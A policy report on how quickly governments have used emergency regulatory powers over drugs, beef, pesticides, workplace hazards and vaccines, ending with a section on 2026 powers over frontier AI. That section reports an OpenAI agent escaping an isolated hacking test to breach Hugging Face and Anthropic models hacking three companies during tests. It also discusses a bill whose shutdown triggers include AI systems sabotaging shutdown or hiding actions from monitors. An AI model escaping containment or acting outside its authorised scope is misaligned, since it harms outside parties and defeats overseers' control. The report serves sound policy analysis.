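| Drugs | Notice | Temporary control | Permanent control | Days to temporary control | Days to permanent control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylone, a stimulant | 8 September 2011 | 21 October 2011 | 12 April 2013 | 43 | 582 |
| Ten related stimulants | 28 January 2014 | 7 March 2014 | 1 March 2017 | 38 | 1,128 |
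| Chemical relatives of fentanyl, as a class | 29 December 2017 | 6 February 2018 | 16 July 2025 | 39 | 2,756 |

Temporary control of methylone began 539 days before permanent control, but this gap overstates the time saved, because nobody needs to hurry the ordinary procedure once a drug is under temporary control. DEA finished the first two permanent rules only about a week before the temporary orders would have expired. After Congress allowed longer orders, the next permanent rule also took longer, although two cases are too few to show that the longer limit caused the delay.

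Congress can also control a drug directly, which provides another comparison. DEA's October 2011 order covered two more stimulants, mephedrone and MDPV, which Congress controlled permanently in July 2012. For those two drugs, the emergency power saved at most 262 days, since Congress might have acted sooner without the order. Even a few months are significant when sellers can switch products quickly.

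Emergency scheduling saves time by postponing the health evaluation. The ordinary procedure was once just as quick after a proposal was published. *Scheduling Actions*, the DEA's official list, shows that in 1971 the government moved amphetamine to a stricter schedule 42 days after publishing the proposal. But the government already controlled and understood amphetamine, whereas nobody has studied most new drugs.

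The power also does not shorten the time before DEA decides to use it. American laboratories had found synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that imitate cannabis, in herbal products by the end of 2008. DEA published its notice on 24 November 2010 and put five of them under temporary control on 1 March 2011. The legal stage took 97 days, after a wait of about two years.

The fentanyl order shows a drawback of controlling substances before evaluating them. Traffickers kept altering the molecule to escape each ban, so DEA controlled a whole class defined by chemical structure. The class could include thousands of substances that nobody had made yet, and some may turn out to be harmless or medically useful. Three years later, in March 2021, the health department had not finished its evaluation. Congress extended the order several times, finally until 30 September 2025, and then made the controls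 permanent. Police and customs encounters with uncontrolled fentanyl relatives fell after the order, but GAO did not establish why.

### Europe's reform of 2018

The European Union has no equivalent of the DEA's temporary order, so it tried to shorten the ordinary procedure. Under a 2005 Council decision, the EU's drugs agency had 12 weeks to assess a substance's risks, the European Commission had six weeks to propose a ban, and the Council of national ministers then voted. Member states had a year to ban the drug. Rules that have applied since 23 November 2018 halve the time for the assessment and for the national bans, and let the Commission decide by itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months.

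The dates below come from the drugs agency and the EU's Official Journal.

| Drug | Rules | Risk assessment | EU decision | Deadline for national bans | Months from assessment to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mephedrone | Old | July 2010 | December 2010 | December 2011 | 17 |
| Alpha-PVP | Old | November 2015 | June 2016 | July 2017 | 20 |
| Isotonitazene | New | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 | 12 |
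| 3-MMC | New | November 2021 | March 2022 | February 2023 | 15 |

These four cases suggest a saving of about five months, close to the six months that the reform cut from the national deadline. The other steps barely sped up. For 3-MMC, more than four months passed between the Commission's decision and its publication. In 2013 the Commission said that a ban took at least two years and proposed cutting this to ten months. Neither of the two recent cases met that target, even when measured only from the risk assessment. Ministers and Parliament also dropped the part of the 2013 proposal that most resembled the American power, a temporary ban on sales to consumers.

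Even five months may overstate the effect on users, because the last column shows deadlines and many governments act well before them. The United Kingdom, for example, banned mephedrone in April 2010, three months before the EU's assessment. A shorter deadline helps only in countries that were waiting for the EU, but sellers would otherwise have based themselves in those countries.

The stages before the risk assessment vary much more in length. Isotonitazene, an opioid, reached the EU's early-warning system in 2019, and its risk assessment followed within about a year. The system had been monitoring 3-MMC since 2012, nine years before that drug's assessment. Part of that wait was reasonable, because 3-MMC became widespread only later.

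### The ban on British beef

On 20 March 1996 the British health secretary told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Scientific advisers thought the most likely cause was exposure to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. On 27 March the European Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef worldwide.

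In March 1996, the European Commission banned exports of British beef within a week of Britain announcing a probable link between BSE and a new human disease. It could act that quickly because two directives, of 1989 and 1990, already let it restrict trade in animals and animal products. They required only that a disease or other cause was likely to be a serious hazard to animals or people, so the Commission did not need proof of harm. It had to consult a committee of national veterinary officials, but it needed no new legislation. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, holding that the institutions need not wait until the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent.

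The Commission's power saved less time than it seems, because France and Belgium closed their borders to British beef the day after the announcement and other governments followed within days. The Commission's decision mainly extended the ban to the remaining members and to British exports outside the EU.

The earlier stages had taken far longer. British government scientists identified BSE in November 1986, and the United Kingdom banned the suspect cattle feed in July 1988. In February 1989 an official working party judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. The United Kingdom removed the riskiest offal from human food that November. In May 1990 scientists reported a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE could spread to species that did not normally catch it. France, West Germany and Italy then stopped imports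 of British beef, but dropped their bans in June 1990 after the EU agreed on limited safeguards. By March 1996 the disease had struck more than 150,000 British cattle.

The response took nine years and four months from November 1986, and the week after the announcement made up about 0.2 per cent of that time. A new law could not have eliminated all of the earlier delay, because the human disease takes years to appear and scientists had no human cases to study until the mid-1990s. But the Commission could have acted on weaker evidence, since the directives required only a likely hazard. Governments and the Commission had the power to impose a full ban for most of the 1990s but judged that the evidence did not justify one.

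The 1996 ban also came after most of the danger had passed. People's exposure was probably highest in the 1980s, before the offal ban, so each day saved in 1996 prevented much less harm than a day saved in 1988 would have. The 1996 ban did not protect British consumers, because beef remained on sale in the United Kingdom.

The Commission was much slower when the burden fell on every member state. In July 1997 it used the same directives to order the removal of high-risk cattle tissues, such as brain and spinal cord, from food and feed throughout the EU. Governments that had found no BSE in their own herds objected, and the EU postponed the start several times. A revised rule took effect on 1 October 2000, 38 months after the original decision. Germany found its first case in a German-born cow eight weeks later.

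## Why are emergency powers left unused, struck down or misused?

Holders of emergency powers often wait before using them, as the European Commission did over British beef, and sometimes with good reason. When they do act, a court may block the measure or the hazard may never arrive. Governments also use these powers for purposes that have little to do with the emergency.

### A weedkiller and a missing study

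On 6 August 2024 EPA suspended all sales and use of DCPA (brand name Dacthal), a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. It was the agency's first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, according to EPA (2024). In a study on rats, small doses had disturbed the thyroid hormones of fetuses, and in people such changes can permanently harm a child's brain development. The harmful dose was a tenth of one that left the mothers' thyroids unaffected, so a pregnant farmworker might never notice anything wrong. EPA estimated that some pregnant workers handling DCPA could be taking in 4 to 20 times the amount it considered safe.

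The order took effect as soon as it was signed, but EPA had asked for the study in 2013. The dates below come from EPA's announcement and the order, printed in the Federal Register (2024).

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA asks for more than 20 studies and sets a deadline for the thyroid study | 2013 | January 2016 | 2 to 3 years |
| The manufacturer, AMVAC, is late with the thyroid study | January 2016 | August 2022 | 6 years 7 months |
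| EPA assesses the risk | August 2022 | May 2023 | 9 months |
| EPA negotiates with AMVAC and prepares the order | May 2023 | August 2024 | 15 months |

The company's lateness accounts for about three-fifths of the time. EPA had also seen signs of thyroid effects in rats by 1999, about 14 years before it asked for the study.

AMVAC had little reason to hurry, because it could keep selling DCPA while the evidence was missing, even though American law requires the manufacturer to show that a pesticide is safe enough to sell. EPA can suspend a product whose maker fails to supply required data, but it did not give notice of a suspension until April 2022, more than six years after the deadline. The thyroid study arrived four months later. The notice may well have hurried it, though the study was probably already under way, since AMVAC had sent a preliminary report in May 2021. In August 2023 EPA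 suspended DCPA because other studies were still missing. It lifted the suspension in November, when AMVAC supplied them, six months after EPA's own assessment had found serious risks to unborn children.

The legal test explains part of the last 15 months. EPA must first find an "imminent hazard", meaning that the pesticide would probably do more harm than good during the time it takes to cancel it. It must then find that the danger is too urgent to wait for a suspension hearing, which one court expected to last three or four months. Because the first finding weighs harm against benefit, EPA also had to work out what growers would lose, and growers of bok choy and kale had few alternatives. Meanwhile AMVAC kept offering concessions, such as dropping use on turf and leaving buffers around fields, and EPA concluded that none would be enough.

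The emergency order let EPA act without waiting for a cancellation hearing, which it assumed would take at least 18 months. But EPA spent most of the time this could have saved deciding whether to use the power. If it had started to cancel DCPA in May 2023, it could, on the same assumption, have finished by about November 2024, only three months after the emergency order.

A power that an agency rarely uses can still work as a threat. In March 2024 EPA warned AMVAC that it might seek an emergency suspension, and in April the company said it had stopped selling its remaining DCPA product. But EPA could not enforce that promise, and growers could still lawfully spray the stocks they had.

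### Emergency standards at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, often used its emergency power in its first years, and courts blocked about half of the rules it issued that way. Its ordinary procedure is very slow. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that 58 significant standards OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010 took 93 months on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

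OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard that takes effect on publication, without notice or public comment. It must show that workers face "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary to protect them, and it must issue a permanent standard within six months. *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (Szymendera, 2022), a report for Congress, lists all 11 emergency standards from 1971 to 2021.

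| Year | Subject | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Asbestos | No challenge |
| 1973 | Organophosphorus pesticides | Court struck it down |
| 1973 | Fourteen carcinogens | Court upheld 12 and struck down 2 |
| 1974 | Vinyl chloride | No challenge |
| 1976 | Diving | Court suspended it |
| 1977 | Benzene | Court suspended it |
| 1977 | DBCP, a pesticide | No challenge |
| 1978 | Acrylonitrile | Court refused to suspend it |
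| 1983 | Asbestos | Court suspended it and struck it down |
| 2021 | COVID-19 in health care | OSHA withdrew most of it before a ruling |
| 2021 | COVID-19 vaccination or testing | Supreme Court suspended it |

Opponents or unions challenged eight of the 11. Courts blocked five completely and one in part.

An appeals court struck down OSHA's emergency asbestos standard of November 1983, which had lowered the limit for asbestos in workplace air. OSHA had estimated from long-term studies that six months at the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found this projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger within that time. It also thought the standard unnecessary, partly because OSHA was working towards a permanent one within a year. OSHA issued the permanent standard in June 1986, 31 months after the emergency one. If OSHA's estimate was right, keeping the lower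 limit in place throughout would have prevented about 400 eventual deaths from exposure in those months.

The asbestos ruling shows how hard the test is to meet. Proving that a substance kills usually takes years of study, and by then a court may doubt that the danger is an emergency. An agency can easily argue that a new hazard is urgent, but it has little data.

The vaccination standard failed because of its scope. Published on 5 November 2021, it required employers with 100 or more staff to mandate either vaccination or weekly tests and face coverings. One appeals court suspended it the next day, and another restored it on 17 December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court suspended it again by six votes to three because, it said, Congress had given the labour secretary power over workplace safety but not over public health in general, according to *OSHA Issues Emergency Temporary Standard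 on Vaccination and Testing* from ASSP, a safety professionals' association. Network for Public Health Law's *OSHA’s COVID-19 Vaccination Mandate Standard for Large Employers* (2022) likewise interprets the decision as a finding that the secretary lacked authority. Better evidence about the virus would not have given the secretary that authority. OSHA had promised not to penalise anyone before 10 January, so it could have enforced the standard for only three days before the ruling.

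### How expected lawsuits discourage use

After 1983, OSHA issued no emergency standard for almost 38 years. By 2012 it had received 23 petitions for emergency standards and had generally denied them.

An agency might give up on the quick route if its emergency standards often fail in court. By 1983 courts had left four of OSHA's nine emergency standards intact. Suppose that an emergency standard would save 60 lives if it survived, and that the same staff could instead work on an ordinary standard that would save 30 (both figures are invented). With a four-in-nine chance of survival, the emergency standard would save about 27 lives on average, fewer than the ordinary one. Each defeat also encourages the next company to sue and can damage ordinary rules on the same subject. After two defeats in court over benzene, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard.

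Several outside experts told GAO that the threat of litigation discourages OSHA from issuing standards of any kind. But OSHA officials said the agency is frequently sued and does not try to make its rules "bulletproof", although they agreed that the emergency test was hard to meet. They gave the example of diacetyl, a butter flavouring that researchers had linked to severe lung disease in popcorn factories. When unions asked for an emergency standard in 2006, OSHA thought it could probably prove grave danger. But manufacturers had begun to improve ventilation and use less of the chemical, which made it harder to show that a standard was necessary.

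Politics also affects whether emergency powers are used. OSHA issued its first emergency standard on COVID-19 on 21 June 2021, almost 17 months after the United States declared a public health emergency. The Trump administration had called such a standard unnecessary. Virginia, Michigan, Oregon and California, which run their own workplace safety programmes, all issued emergency rules in 2020, Virginia's almost 11 months before OSHA's. OSHA issued a standard once a new administration wanted one, so the federal legal test was not the only obstacle.

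California also had a rule that applied without an emergency finding. Since 2009, it had required hospitals and some other workplaces to protect staff against airborne diseases, including with proper respirators. The rule covered these diseases as a class, so nobody had to spend time arguing about whether it applied to COVID-19, but it could not fix the shortage of respirators.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

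American health officials acted quickly in 1976 against a pandemic that never came. In early February, soldiers with flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey turned out to have a virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed it had spread among more than 200 recruits. On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers recommended immunising the population, and later that month President Gerald Ford announced a national programme. He had no standing power to run one, so Congress had to fund it and later pass a law on liability.

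*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the pressure to decide. Makers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and then could not restart for several months. People under 50 had no antibodies to the 1976 virus. In earlier pandemics, nobody had identified the virus early enough to make vaccine on a large scale.

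One adviser wanted the government to make the vaccine and store it. Officials could then have watched for further cases before injecting anyone, which would have kept their options open, as in Arrow and Fisher's model. The drawback was that flu might have spread across the country faster than they could vaccinate people. The programme eventually took ten weeks to vaccinate 45 million people, about a fifth of the population. Officials could also have vaccinated only people at high risk and stored the remaining vaccine.

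Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December. By then there was no sign of the virus spreading, but doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 patients who fell ill between October 1976 and January 1977. Of these, 532 had recently had the swine flu vaccine, or about 12 per million vaccinated people. The other 566 came from roughly 170 million people, or about 3 per million. On these crude figures, the vaccine was associated with about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The true figure could be lower, because doctors who had heard of the link were more likely to report vaccinated patients. History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* reports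 more than 30 deaths among people who developed the syndrome.

Reviewers disagreed about the decision. Sencer, who directed CDC in 1976 and lost that job in February 1977, defends it with his colleague Millar. They argue that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, and that the direct cost of $137 million was small beside that of a pandemic. But they accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate, and they think Ford's personal involvement made the programme harder to change or stop. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, had to decide within two weeks of taking office whether to release the remaining flu vaccine. He commissioned *The Swine Flu Affair* from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who criticised officials for deciding more at the outset than they needed to and for not planning when to reconsider.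 Their criticism is more useful for designing an emergency power because it does not depend on knowing that no pandemic would come.

### Does easier access lead to more abuse?

After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey declared a state of emergency. His government detained thousands of people without trial, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the president more power. The emergency was real, but the government went far beyond what the coup attempt required.

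Cross-national studies examine whether emergency powers are misused more where constitutions make emergencies easier to declare. *Emergencies*, a study of natural disasters, covers up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. It scores each constitution on six features. Three concern how hard it is to declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must agree and on what grounds. The other three concern what the government gains, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. The study then compares deaths and human rights after disasters, allowing for the number of people affected, national income and type of government. Basic rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

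Among the 853 declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues collected, autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters. In a subset of 97 emergencies over domestic events, declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where the constitution listed more grounds for one. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that permissive provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic too. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports that constitutional rules also affect whether governments declare emergencies at all, and that even governments that came to power by military coup seem to respond to these rules.

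Stricter rules do not always go with less recorded abuse. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, and pandemic emergencies were more likely to be unlawful in democracies and in countries with a stronger rule of law. This may partly reflect how researchers measure abuse. An extra approval step gives a government another rule to break, while a constitution that permits almost anything makes abuse lawful. Breaches may also be easier to document in countries with independent courts and a free press.

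The studies are observational, so something else about a country might explain both its constitution and its conduct. They also deal with national states of emergency, in which governments can suspend civil rights. A power to withdraw one pesticide gives a government much less to abuse. The evidence therefore supports caution about broad executive powers more than about narrow powers over particular products.

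### Safeguards and their costs

A vague trigger can make a power harder to use. Congress never defined "grave danger" and courts have given no clear guidance, so OSHA cannot predict whether a standard will survive in court. A trigger can be precise and still easy to meet, like the four-question test for reporting outbreaks to WHO. The finding about constitutions that list many grounds for an emergency gives some support to short lists, but it comes from only 97 cases.

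Expiry dates matter mostly because of what officials must do before them. EPA's emergency order lapses unless the agency starts cancellation within 90 days. OSHA must finish a permanent standard within six months, although its ordinary standards take almost eight years on average. It finished within a year for five early emergency standards, all before 1980, when Congress and the courts had imposed fewer procedures. In December 2021 it withdrew most of its health care standard because the six months had run out. Virginia and Oregon replaced their emergency COVID-19 rules with permanent ones in about six months, so the deadline is workable where the ordinary procedure is short. The disaster study did not include duration among its six features, so it cannot show whether expiry dates reduce abuse.

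Courts can restrain an agency, and they have stopped OSHA several times. How much review hinders an agency depends on how strict the judges are and whether the measure stays in force in the meantime. OSHA needs "substantial evidence", and a court can suspend its standard within a day. A court reviewing EPA's emergency order may consider only whether the agency acted arbitrarily or broke procedure, and the order stays in force during any expedited hearing before the agency. But lenient review does not guarantee use, as EPA used this power once in almost 40 years.

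**Legislatures.** Legislatures can speed officials up as well as restrain them. Nine of the 58 OSHA standards had a timetable set by Congress or a court, and they took 55 months on average, against about 100 for the rest. This gap may overstate the effect of deadlines, because Congress may set them for easier or more popular rules. Congress can also cancel rules, as it did with OSHA's rule on strain injuries after more than eight years of preparation.

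There is little evidence that publishing reasons improves decisions. WHO's emergency committees now write much longer statements but still apply the criteria inconsistently. Publication does let outsiders check the record. For example, they can date the delays over DCPA only because of EPA's order. In 1976 US officials explained their swine flu vaccination programme badly. Newspapers reported its cost as $1.9 billion, about 14 times the real figure, and many people concluded that the motive was political.

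**Rehearsal.** South Korea had used its testing power once before 2020, and it expanded its laboratories much faster that year than in 2016, though other things had also changed. The US swine flu programme lacked legal preparation. In January 1976, before the Fort Dix outbreak, CDC proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. An official returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem." Months later, manufacturers refused to release vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, and vaccination had to wait about seven weeks for the new law to take effect. The delay did some good, because it left less time to vaccinate people against a virus that was not spreading.

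### Narrow triggers and late action

A narrow trigger makes officials prove more before they act, which prevents abuse but can also prevent timely use. Suppose officials face 100 alarms, of which 10 are real (the numbers are invented). Requiring more proof could stop them from acting on some of the 90 false alarms, but it could also delay or block action on some of the 10 real ones.

| Trigger | Real hazards acted on | Real hazards missed | False alarms acted on |
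|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Narrow | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The broad trigger catches five more real hazards but raises 27 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a real hazard does more than 5.4 times as much damage as acting on a false alarm. That condition is plausible for a flu pandemic but much harder to meet for a power to detain people or close newspapers, because a dishonest government will invent alarms.

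Governments can reduce the conflict by setting different triggers for different measures. Anyone drafting a power to shut down an AI company's systems faces the same choice. Weak evidence can justify demanding data or making and storing a vaccine, because these measures do little harm if the alarm is false. Banning a product or injecting millions of people needs stronger evidence. American pesticide law already works this way, since EPA can suspend a product over missing studies without proving that it is dangerous. EPA could have used this power against the herbicide DCPA from January 2016, but did not begin to until April 2022.

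## What powers over frontier AI exist, and how quickly have they been used?

In June 2026 the United States government used export law to restrict two new AI models within three days of their release. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A month later, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Export law was of little use there, and members of Congress responded with bills, none of which had passed by December. The European Commission had held powers written for frontier models since August.

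### The June order

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to National Law Review, they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, and a limited group received Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The apparent concern was that users could bypass the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

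Dasgupta (2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on exporting civilian goods and technology with possible military uses. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, in which he required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws that let the government control technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controls.

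The order applied to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers that day because, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports, it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
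|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts access and Anthropic disables both models | 3 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | 21 |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 begins to return | 22 |

Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could do what the demonstration showed. It also said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

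The government published no reasons, so its account comes mostly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking requests to fix the problem seriously. The article's sources also say officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials first called with no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Both sides had an interest in their version, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the administration had to justify an order that cut off American customers too.

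If the official's account is right, the company's attitude was part of the reason for the order, and an export licence is an odd remedy for a company's attitude. If Anthropic's account is right, the government recalled a widely used product over a minor flaw. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the technical evidence.

### Fast law with a poor fit

The order was quicker than New Zealand's firearms restriction or the European ban on British beef. Fox Business reports that researchers at Amazon found the weakness after the release, so the response lag was at most three days. Commerce could impose the licence requirement by writing to one company, without first publishing a proposal, consulting anyone or holding a hearing.

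The same law was poorly suited to the problem, because export controls restrict who receives a technology and the concern was what any user could make the model do. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans could have kept using a model with the alleged weakness, while Anthropic's foreign engineers lost the access they might have needed to repair it. National Law Review calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that companies that use a restricted model may also have to find every internal tool that sends requests to it, since foreign employees could be using the model indirectly.

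The letter also contained no standard that Anthropic could meet to end the restriction, so the two sides negotiated one. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security problems on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious use, and work on standards for later models. Congress might reasonably impose such duties on every company by statute, but here one company accepted them to get its product back.

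The government also got results without an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The recent restrictions on Anthropic may have made the request more persuasive, though no public evidence shows that they did.

It is unknown whether the speed prevented any harm. Anthropic said it had heard of no case of the weakness causing harm, and the government has published nothing to the contrary. In the insurance formula from the first section, D (the days saved) was clearly above zero, but H (the harm per day) may have been close to zero.

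### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the agent had escaped from an isolated test of its hacking skills, in which OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off. OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July.

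Officials did much less than in June, as far as the public record shows. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release and voluntarily reporting incidents. Two days later House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, both with emergency powers. The White House was already working on voluntary security standards and, according to Bloomberg, considering a new body to vet models, but neither put any duty on OpenAI that month. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating the AI industry, but according to Axios that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it can't count as a response.

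The export power would not have helped much, because it works by cutting off foreign users and the breach came from an internal test of two models, one of which OpenAI had not released. A licence requirement could have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the models, but the test could have gone on without them. American computer crime law covers break-ins, but it mainly punishes people afterwards, and prosecutors usually have to prove intent. Applying it to a company whose software chose the target would be difficult.

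A power designed for the purpose might not have stopped the attack either. The agents had finished by 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility, so an order on 21 July could only have prevented another breach. The delay that mattered was in detecting the attack. The most useful legal duties would have been ones already in force before the test, governing how companies isolate and monitor their models.

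Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In both cases the public depended on companies to report what their systems had done.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a dangerous AI system. Anadolu gives the main terms:

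- **Coverage.** The bill applies to systems whose development took computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it.
- **Preparation.** Companies must be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a system's computing power, disable single capabilities and shut it down completely.
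- **Triggers.** The listed incidents include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, pursues a goal its developer did not intend or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage also counts.
- **Orders.** DHS must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and match its order to the severity and urgency of the danger.
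- **Penalties.** Breaking the general rules can cost $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order $20 million a day.
- **Appeal.** A company can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and can later go to a federal appeals court in Washington. Asking DHS to reconsider does not suspend the order.

Several triggers require no harm. DHS can act, for example, if it finds that a system has hidden its actions from monitors. This trigger is easier to meet than OSHA's "grave danger" test, at least if a company's records show the behaviour. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days.

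The July breach might not have counted as an incident under the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The agent's escape began inside such a test. The exclusion makes sense for most tests, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and companies would test less if provoking it could bring a shutdown order. But a test that damages an outside company is no longer contained, and the bill's drafters could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test.

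The revenue threshold, which Broadband Breakfast describes as money earned from the system in the previous year, raises a similar problem. Fable 5 had existed for three days when Commerce acted, so on its own it had earned nothing in the previous year. If officials counted each model separately, new models would fall outside the law in the months when people know least about them. Counting all the Claude models as one technology would avoid this. Roll Call reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so it could decide how to count them.

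The fines may also be too small to force companies to obey. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year (an invented figure) takes in about $137 million a day, so defying an emergency order would cost it roughly 15 per cent of a day's revenue. Most companies would obey anyway, as Anthropic did in June, because open defiance of the government has other consequences.

In support of the bill, Lieu argues that AI systems now act as well as answer questions, and that the government needs a clear authority and process for stopping a rogue one. Supporters add that no current law guarantees a company can switch off its most powerful model. In June Anthropic showed that it could do so within hours, at least for models on its own service. The bill would extend that ability to partial shutdowns, so officials could order a company to disable one function and leave the rest running.

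Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that OpenAI's system did what its testers directed it to do, and that officials are very unlikely to be able to use such a power in time to stop a cyberattack. The timing of the July attack supports his second point. He also expects companies to do no more than the legal minimum, and American developers to lose ground to Chinese ones that the law does not cover.

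His strongest objection is that a government that can switch off a communications technology can use that power against speech. Congress considered emergency powers over the internet in 2010 and dropped the idea partly for this reason. But the June order shows that officials can already take an AI model offline without publishing reasons or following a graded scale. The bill would give companies more protection than they had under that order, but only if officials used it instead of export law, and its reported terms do not require that.

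### Powers already enacted

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission direct powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's admission. It can now:

1. require documents and information from the company
2. evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, including by demanding access to it
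3. ask the company to reduce a serious risk
4. ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the invented company above would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American bill's highest fines.

The first two powers need little proof, so the Commission can start gathering evidence while a danger is still uncertain. Later steps are slower because the Commission normally has to hear the company before it acts, although it can skip this in urgent cases. The Act suits a regulator building a case over weeks or months better than one responding to an attack in progress. The Act covers models on the European market, so a model that a company is still testing internally may fall outside these powers.

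The AI Act also lets the Commission update the threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk and places extra duties on its maker. The threshold is currently 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a rule that it adopts alone and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of ministers objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months. This procedure closely resembles tacit acceptance in shipping law and is much quicker than passing a new statute. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so it need not wait for a general change if that model turns out to be dangerous.

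American states have mostly enacted duties to plan and report. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, summarises the main ones.

| State | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Safety and reporting duties under the RAISE Act | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits | 2028 |
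| Connecticut | Internal channels for reporting risks, and protection for whistleblowers | – |

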